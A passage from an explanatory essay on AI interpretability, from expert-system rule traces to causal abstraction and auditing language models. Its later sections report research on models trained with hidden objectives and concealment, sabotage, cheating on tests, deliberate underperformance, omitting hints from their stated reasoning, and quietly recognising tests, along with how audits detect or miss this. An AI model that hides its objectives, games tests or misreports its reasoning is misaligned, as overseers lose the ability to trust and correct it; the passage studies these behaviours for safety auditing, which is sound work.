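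After training, the researchers test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as always fetching the previous value or fetching the largest recent one. For each tiny network, a program searches for a short formula that reproduces its outputs. The results are then assembled into Python code. One network learned to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1, and 0 otherwise. In slightly tidied form, its code was:

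```
v      = 3.57 × (previous − 0.41) × (current − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 × v + 0.17 × current + 0.17 × previous
```

Nobody would write the rule this way, and it is hard to see what the code does. Multiplying it out and rounding gives

```
output = current + previous − 2 × current × previous
```

which is easy to check. Two zeros give 0, a zero and a one give 1, and two ones give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

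The extracted programs were completely accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The lowest accuracy was 2%, on a task called "magnetic". The method also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a falling object's height. But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate applies only to problems that suited the method.

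The code depends partly on the restrictions the designers choose. One network normally calculated the larger of two numbers, but when the researchers removed the tiny networks, it learned to point an attention head at the larger number instead. Both programs correctly describe their own networks. Extra capacity also makes the code longer. The program for a four-layer network that added two numbers was 78 lines long, though a penalty during training cut this to 22.

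Decompiling, like TREPAN, starts from a network trained in the ordinary way, but it may not find a readable program. The Discrete Transformer is closer to the N-of-M method because it needs a network built for the purpose. Like weight-sparse transformers, it can't explain existing models and gives up some ability. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. *Learning Transformer Programs* also reports that people could write a perfect program of the required form for many tasks, but training failed to find it.

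### What success on a language model would require

The networks in these experiments were small. Huang and colleagues decompiled networks with at most four layers, and the Discrete Transformers in the main experiments had one or two layers and handled sequences of ten items. Nearly all the tasks were artificial and had a known correct answer, which made it much easier to recognise a good program.

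Describing GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, takes a vast number of rules. Friedman and colleagues gave each attention head 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, the model's 144 heads would need about 29 million rules. Some would be repetitive or unnecessary, but the list would still be far longer than XCON's, even without rules for the MLP layers.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked with the largest models so far. They showed a language model examples of an attention head's patterns and asked it to write a Python program that reproduces them. They then substituted the programs' output for the heads' attention patterns in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

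This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers replaced the easiest heads first, and many of those only attend to the first token. In TinyLlama, one of the three models, replacing heads with programs worked no better than switching them off until about a quarter of the heads were gone. For nearly every head they checked in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. A program also reproduces only where a head attends, and the head's learned weights still determine what it copies.

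Turning an entire language model into a program is probably not a sensible goal. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and Huang and colleagues doubt that one would reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. A program for one limited task is more plausible. The network that copied strings without repeated symbols used a two-step program that finds where the current symbol occurred earlier, then outputs the symbol that came after it. Researchers have found the same mechanism, known as an induction head, in real language models.

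To succeed, such a program would have to specify which prompts it covers and predict the model's answers to new ones, including the wrong ones. The test prompts should include deliberate attempts to break the program, like the web addresses containing "twitter". Replacing the parts it describes with the program should barely change the model's behaviour, and should preserve that behaviour much better than deleting those parts does. Editing a line of the program should change the model's answers in the way the edit implies, as editing a rule did in MYCIN. None of these methods has yet passed all these tests for even one task in a large language model.

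## When a readable account is true of the network

A readable account of a network can meet three different standards. Fidelity, the usual standard in rule extraction, requires only that the account produce the same outputs as the network. Faithfulness also requires the account's steps to match the causal steps inside the network. Uniqueness requires that no rival account passes the same tests. Researchers often call both of the first two standards "faithfulness". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the steps.

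### Two rule sets for one lamp

A staircase lamp has a switch at the bottom and another at the top, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. Two different rule sets describe it:

```
Rule set 1
IF at least one switch is up, THEN P.
IF both switches are up, THEN Q.
IF P and not Q, THEN the lamp is on.
```

Rule set 2
IF only the bottom switch is up, THEN R.
IF only the top switch is up, THEN S.
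IF R or S, THEN the lamp is on.
```

Suppose a small network controls the lamp. Each input is 1 if the switch is up, and "step" gives 1 for a total above zero and 0 otherwise:

```
h1   = step(bottom + top − 0.5)
h2   = step(bottom + top − 1.5)
lamp = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)
```

Both rule sets have a fidelity of 100%, because they agree with the network for all four positions of the switches. Only rule set 1 is faithful, because the unit h1 is on exactly when P is true and h2 is on exactly when Q is true. The hidden layer does not represent R or S. Its values are 1 and 0 whichever single switch is up, so they cannot distinguish R from S.

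Uniqueness is harder to establish. Here is a larger network that has the same h1 and h2 and two more hidden units:

```
h3   = step(bottom − top − 0.5)
h4   = step(top − bottom − 0.5)
lamp = step(h1 − h2 + h3 + h4 − 0.5)
```

The lamp works as before. If an inspector deletes h3 and h4, the other two units still run it correctly by rule set 1. If the inspector deletes h1 and h2 instead, the remaining units run it correctly by rule set 2. An inspector who checks an account by deleting the units it leaves out will therefore confirm whichever of the two accounts they try. The complete account includes all four units, but someone who has found a pair that works has little reason to keep looking.

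### Kolen's objection to extracted machines

Researchers who extracted rules from networks faced this problem early. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries its hidden values forward from each step to the next. By the early 1990s, several groups had trained such networks to recognise formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They then extracted finite-state machines from the networks. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. To build one, the researchers divided the network's possible hidden values into regions, treated each region as a state, and recorded the moves between regions.

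In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that this procedure can produce machines that aren't really there. One reason is sensitivity to initial conditions. Two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and hidden values that are close together may not meet that condition. One of Kolen's examples is a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number and drop the whole part. An observer writes A if the number is in the lowest third, B if it is in the middle third and C if it is in the highest. Two nearly equal starting points give:

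```
0.100:   A A B C B A B C B
0.101:   A A B C B A B C C
```

The gap between the two numbers doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.256 by the ninth letter. Smaller regions would only delay the split. A machine built from these three regions would also look random, because A sometimes leads to A and sometimes to B, even though the rule involves no chance. Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units. A thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01 began to give different outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the network's whole range.

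Kolen's other reason is that the result depends on how the observer divides up the states. For example, an observer might look at a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel at regular intervals, writing r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. At a steady speed, each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of the same length, give or take one. Records from wheels at many different speeds together form a context-free language. No finite-state machine can recognise it, because the machine would have to count the r's, and that number has no upper limit. If the observer divides the view of the same wheels into right, centre and left, three runs have to match instead of two, and the records form a context-sensitive language, which requires a still more powerful kind of machine.

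Kolen allowed one exception, for an engineer who trains a network only to find a finite-state machine and then discards the network. That engineer need not care whether the machine describes the network. Zhou later made the same distinction between rule extraction using networks and rule extraction for networks.

Neither example was a network that had learned a language, and the three-unit network takes no input. Kolen therefore showed that extraction can go wrong, but not that it usually does.

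### Networks that settle into a few states

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, had much more success with trained networks. They used the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark in which each language is a set of strings made from a's and b's. One language consists of "ab" repeated any number of times, and another contains every string without three a's in a row. They trained recurrent networks with 100 hidden units until the networks recognised each language perfectly.

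Their method starts with a tree that has a state for every prefix of every sample string. It merges two states only if the network gives the same output at both and the hidden values point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99). With 300 sample strings, it found the correct machine for six of the seven languages in every run. For the seventh, three of the five runs produced the correct machine, and the machines' outputs matched the network's on an average of 99.6% of test strings across the runs.

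Merrill and Tsilivis don't discuss Kolen, but their explanation partly answers him. Long training tends to push hidden units close to −1 or +1, an effect called saturation. A fully saturated network has a finite number of hidden states, so it is a finite-state machine, and small differences between hidden values disappear instead of growing. More training did make extraction easier. For one language, the network was perfectly accurate after both 2 and 20 passes through the data, but they needed far fewer sample strings to extract the right machine after 20.

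The extracted machine still depends partly on the observer's choices. With a similarity threshold of 0.5 on the language of repeated "ab", the method merged too many states and produced a machine that accepted only the empty string. That mistake is easy to catch by comparing outputs. A more important limitation is that all seven languages were already known to have small machines, so the method had something suitable to find. The researchers also judged the machines by their outputs, which tests fidelity. Because merged states must have similar hidden values, the machines are probably faithful too, but nobody altered a hidden state to check whether the network then behaved as the machine predicted.

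### Swapping an internal state

Researchers now make that kind of change routinely, as in the tests of the Dallas attribution graph. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a network into another. Suppose someone claims that a language model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to: it adds the ones, carries 1 if they come to more than 9, and adds the tens. The test goes like this:

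1. Run the model on 18 + 11, which needs no carry, and save the internal state that supposedly holds the carry.
2. Run the model on 27 + 64, which does need one, but replace that state with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish. The normal answer is 91, but without the carry it should be 81.

Causal abstraction turns this test into a definition, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and from changes in one to changes in the other, such that for every permitted change

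```
translate( run(network with the change) )
    = run(algorithm with the translated change)
```

For an algorithm to be a true account of the network, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

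This test shows that rule set 1 is not a complete account of the larger lamp network, which deletion failed to show. If only the bottom switch is up and we replace h2 with the value it has when both switches are up, rule set 1 predicts that the lamp will go off, but h3 keeps it on.

In a distributed representation, no single unit holds the carry, so researchers first need a map from the units to new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate and convert the result back to unit values. In the earlier example of two units that encode two diseases, patient A's unit values of 1.0 and 0.6 stand for meningitis at 0.8 and influenza at 0.2. To give A patient B's meningitis value of 0.2 and leave influenza unchanged, a researcher has to set the units to 0.4 and 0.

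Nobody knows the right map for a trained network in advance. A method called distributed alignment search trains a map until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. But this training could produce a map that gives those outputs even if the network doesn't normally use the variable.

### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) how many accounts of one network would pass such tests. They trained a network on the lamp problem, which logicians call exclusive or (XOR). With two hidden layers of three units each, the network was small enough for a computer to try every possibility.

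They first looked for circuits by running every part of the network that connected the inputs to the output as if it were a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units where swapping states had the effect each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

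When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer units were spare, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

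Not all of these accounts conflict in a way that would matter to a doctor or an engineer. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible accounts, but a network may contain two copies. However, they also found different algorithms that passed the same test perfectly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, by definition, agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

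### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any map, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different hidden states, that each output can be reached from some state of every layer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

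The hidden state roughly identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can send each swap to some state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network does little more than store the input and produce an output.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The researchers tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the answer based on the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

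Most studies have used much simpler maps, so this doesn't make every published result worthless. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which rotate the coordinates, accuracy in the largest model rose during training at about the same time as the model learned the task. They took this as intuitive support for linear maps but admitted they couldn't justify the intuition formally.

### Ways to narrow the choice

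An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also mislead. They imagine a model in which one direction records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and a separate direction determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb. With illustrative numbers, the two states are:

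| Subject | Gender | Verb number (above 0 is plural) | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A researcher who uses the sum as a coordinate can copy the woman's 0.5 into the sentence about the man and leave the difference at −0.5. Converting back gives a gender of 0 and a verb number of 0.5, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap seems to show, absurdly, that the model gives women plural verbs. The researchers produced this effect in a real language model.

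The same thing can happen with a more believable result. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations had failed to locate the carry in two-digit addition, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to find it in two dimensions of the model's activations. Yet when the researchers deleted both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model did not depend on the supposed carry, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

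Another suggestion is to prefer the simplest account. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines several grades of simplicity for circuits, the strictest of which requires that no working circuit has fewer components. In the larger lamp network, the pair h1 and h2 and the pair h3 and h4 both meet this standard, since no single hidden unit is enough, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either rule set. It also failed to single out one account in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who doubted that one extra unit was a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Measuring the length of an explanation instead of counting units makes simplicity depend partly on the reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides that length into the length needed to describe a model's parts and the length needed to interpret them, and calls the latter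 subjective.

Prediction on new inputs is a better test. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, but they deny that every such alignment explains anything. Suppose a child can tell whether the relation between two shapes is the same as the relation between two faces. If the child has a general method for comparing pairs, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. An alignment that works only on the examples used to find it gives no reason to expect success on new ones. In the 2025 experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, and its accuracy was low.

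*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. If a method explains a random network almost as well as a trained one, most of the explanation comes from the method. This comparison shows when a map is too flexible, but it can't distinguish between two accounts that both fit a trained network much better than a random one. For networks with several mechanisms that are each sufficient on their own, the paper recommends more targeted interventions, like the swap of h2 in the lamp network.

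Researchers could also stop requiring that a network have only one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Several accounts may be equally useful to someone who only wants to predict or steer a model. They are less useful to someone judging whether a decision was made for acceptable reasons.

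*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much accounts can differ. The study analysed one behaviour of GPT-2 small, the completion of sentences like the one about Juana, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers mainly responsible. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late ones.

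Some of that disagreement was only about circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27.1%. The circuits were also more consistent than random ones of the same size, so they did contain information about the model. The study covers one small model and one task, but 27.1% is still a lot of disagreement about which part of a network is responsible.

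### Why a rule trace avoids the problem

MYCIN recorded the rules it applied, so nobody had to infer them from its behaviour. Its rule traces were therefore never uncertain, even though many other sets of rules would have given the same advice. The program also translated the rules into English using templates written in advance, whereas alignment search adjusts its translation until the results fit.

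MYCIN's users didn't need to search for a translation, because people had written its rules and built an interpreter to carry them out. But the rules had no special physical presence in the computer, so someone who had only the voltages inside it would have to search for a translation, as with a neural network, and might find several. Geiger and colleagues connect the 2025 theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that loose definitions make it trivially easy for a physical system to count as running a computation.

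## What an auditor can ask of a language model

Language models now produce text that resembles a rule trace. Many newer ones, known as reasoning models, write out steps before they answer, and almost any model will describe how it reached an answer if asked. But MYCIN recorded its trace as it applied its rules, while a language model's account of its reasoning is more output from the same network, and the process that generates the text doesn't check that account against the network's internal steps.

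### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other found the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer without carrying a 1.

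Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through whatever weights reduced its errors. The written account is still a good justification of the answer, because anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is a poor description of what the network did.

Other models may add in a similar way. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits a sum into several smaller ones and solves them in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately finds the remainders after dividing the total by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. That fits the earlier finding that deleting this model's supposed carry hardly affected its addition.

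Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. This lets the model write down an intermediate result and use it later. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short or inserted mistakes. How much this changed the answers varied greatly from task to task. Some written steps therefore contribute to the answer more than others, and a reader can't tell which ones from the text.

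### Whether models mention a hint

A more common test checks whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and an honest account of the reasoning should mention it.

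Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025, with six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. For each of these, Young used a language model to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall, and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

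These figures look much better than the earlier ones, but DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its score rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The method of scoring also matters a lot. Young scored every case a second time by searching for telltale words, such as "professor", and sending only the cases without a match to a panel of three language models:

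| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

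The gap for expert opinion is very large. A model can mention the professor and then defend B on other grounds. A keyword search would find the mention, but the reader wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and 0% of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they might omit it just because they have learned to give short answers.

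*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is fair, because an account can omit one influence and still describe the other steps correctly, but it is less help to someone who needs to know about the omitted influence. A model that mentions the hint may also misdescribe everything else, as Haiku misdescribed its addition, so even a score of 100% would not make written reasoning equivalent to a rule trace.

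### Four teams and a hidden objective

If a model's own account may be incomplete, an auditor needs other evidence. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested what auditors could find with an auditing game. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

The objective concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human judgement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The language model first read documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 mistaken preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further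 training taught the language model to act on 47 of the preferences and not to reveal why.

The trainers held back the other five preferences as a test. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on these five, but one that had learned to seek high scores from reward models should. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, and training made it act on the held-back preferences more often too. This is good evidence of a general objective behind the odd behaviour.

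The auditing teams could draw on behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without such access failed. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, says that some of the teams made productive use of interpretability tools. (Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

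Four teams are too few to show what each tool contributed, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Success depended largely on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data.

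However, the two tools may have helped in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The autoencoder may have been mainly an indirect way to find the incriminating documents. If so, an outside auditor who has the model but not its training data would gain little from it.

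The replication gives some reason for more hope. Every simple method of questioning failed on its model, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had never processed the invented documents contained a feature that was active whenever the model acted on one of its preferences. The feature responded to needless decimal places, film recommendations, reminders to vote and mentions of the Oxford study. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology. The researchers could recognise its significance because they already knew the secret, and they say they don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

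### Descriptions in plain English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool, the natural language autoencoder, that does not depend on the training data in this way. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and the second rebuilds the activation from the English alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In the finished versions, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

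Agents used this tool to play the auditing game. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with unexpected chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the model's activations from when the model was writing the recipe. Some of these descriptions identified the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. With the tool, agents could find the root cause without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The sparse autoencoder, trained on the same general text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

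This is the clearest case so far of an internal tool adding something that data searches and conversation did not. But the researchers read from a layer where earlier work had already found the relevant concept, and descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. The tool also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual preferences, and they did well without it when they could search the early training documents alone.

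The descriptions regularly include invented details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that we should expect this, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose a description reads "words of apology, such as 'sorry'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, the second half could be false and the score would barely change.

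Fidelity has the same weakness when used to test extracted rules. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept this limitation. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses, check them by other means, and give more weight to themes that recur over several tokens.

### When internal tools help

One tool's success in one game is weak evidence of how well internal tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

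The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58% with the best additional tool. That tool used another AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue, then collected the results, without looking inside the model. Internal tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best prompting tool reached 86.6% on the same models. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, internal tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

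Part of the trouble was that the agent used its evidence poorly. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a better agent might get more from the same evidence.

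*Pando* (2026) measures the value of internal tools separately from the value of asking a model to explain itself. The researchers trained a language model to make decisions according to a decision tree, so they knew the correct explanation of its behaviour. An agent saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model also gave truthful explanations, reading them worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, some internal tools helped, especially those that estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

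In all these experiments, researchers had planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own game, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. It found that methods that examine a model's internals were useful but fragile.

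### Audits of released models

Anthropic has also used internal evidence when deciding whether to release its models. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

An auditor would want to ask where the 491 came from, the type of question MYCIN's HOW command answered. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they later outweighed the feature for the tool's 92. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer,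 so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. The descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. The internal evidence led them to a fault that people could confirm and correct, much as TEIRESIAS had led an expert to a missing rule.

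A model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested is harder to confirm. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts produced descriptions suggesting that the model recognised a test. In seven of those ten, the model never said so in its written text. As expected, the measure fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic and rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested. But Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state recording only that a prompt looked artificial would behave in the same way. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, its written text also mentioned being tested more often than the internal measure detected.

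An audit must also be able to clear a model that has nothing wrong with it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this was easier than the auditing game. In Anthropic's own audits, the auditors work for the company that built the model. An outsider would need access to the model's internals to repeat most of this work.

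### Reasons for one decision

Auditors study a model's general behaviour, but a rejected loan applicant wants to know about a single decision. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of some uses altogether, such as mortgage assessments, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected credit applicants to the main reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

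The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the European Union a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a phone company that had turned down an Austrian customer because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

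Both rules require an account that is faithful at least about which factors mattered. A language model's written reasons do not reliably meet that standard. In the hint experiments, they often left out the hint that had changed the answer.

Rerunning the model with one fact changed is more dependable, and it provides what the European court suggested. A lender could find out that an extra €5,000 of income would have led to approval, without looking inside the model. But somebody has to choose which facts to vary, and changing the wording of an application may not affect what the model infers from the rest of it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to alter a concept inside the model and measure how its predictions change. This often revealed substantial bias where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs had found little. Such a result could support a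 complaint about the system as a whole, but it wouldn't tell an applicant why the lender rejected their application.

Attribution graphs come closer to giving the reason for a single decision. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision. The graph showed that the model had inferred pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name, mainly from the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct or gallbladder disorder.

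But this was a textbook case, and attribution graphs give no satisfying explanation for most prompts, so a bank could not rely on them to explain its decision to every rejected applicant. A simpler, additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia would serve the bank better, because the bank could read the main reasons directly from the score.

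## Whether the question that returned is the one that was lost

A doctor who typed WHY into MYCIN and a researcher who traces a language model's features both want to know how a machine reached its answer, but they may mean different things by that. Current research may be returning to a question the field had dropped, or it may be asking a new one. The original question may also have had two parts, only one of which has come back.

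### One continuing question

The case for continuity runs as follows:

1. The builders of expert systems wanted people to be able to find out why a program gave its advice, judge the reason, and correct the program if the reason was bad.
2. People who study neural networks want the same.
3. They started work on this almost as soon as networks became successful.
4. People who keep the same purpose and change only their methods are still asking the same question.

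Gorry described nearly the same purpose in 1973, and it fits much current work. Anthropic's interpretability team now carries out what Lindsey calls forensic investigations of misbehaviour, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers have also returned to the question-and-answer format. A December 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes activation oracles, language models trained to give ordinary-language answers to questions about their own activations.

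The dates also fit, since Gallant's system and Saito and Nakano's search for rules both appeared within about two years of the 1986 paper on backpropagation.

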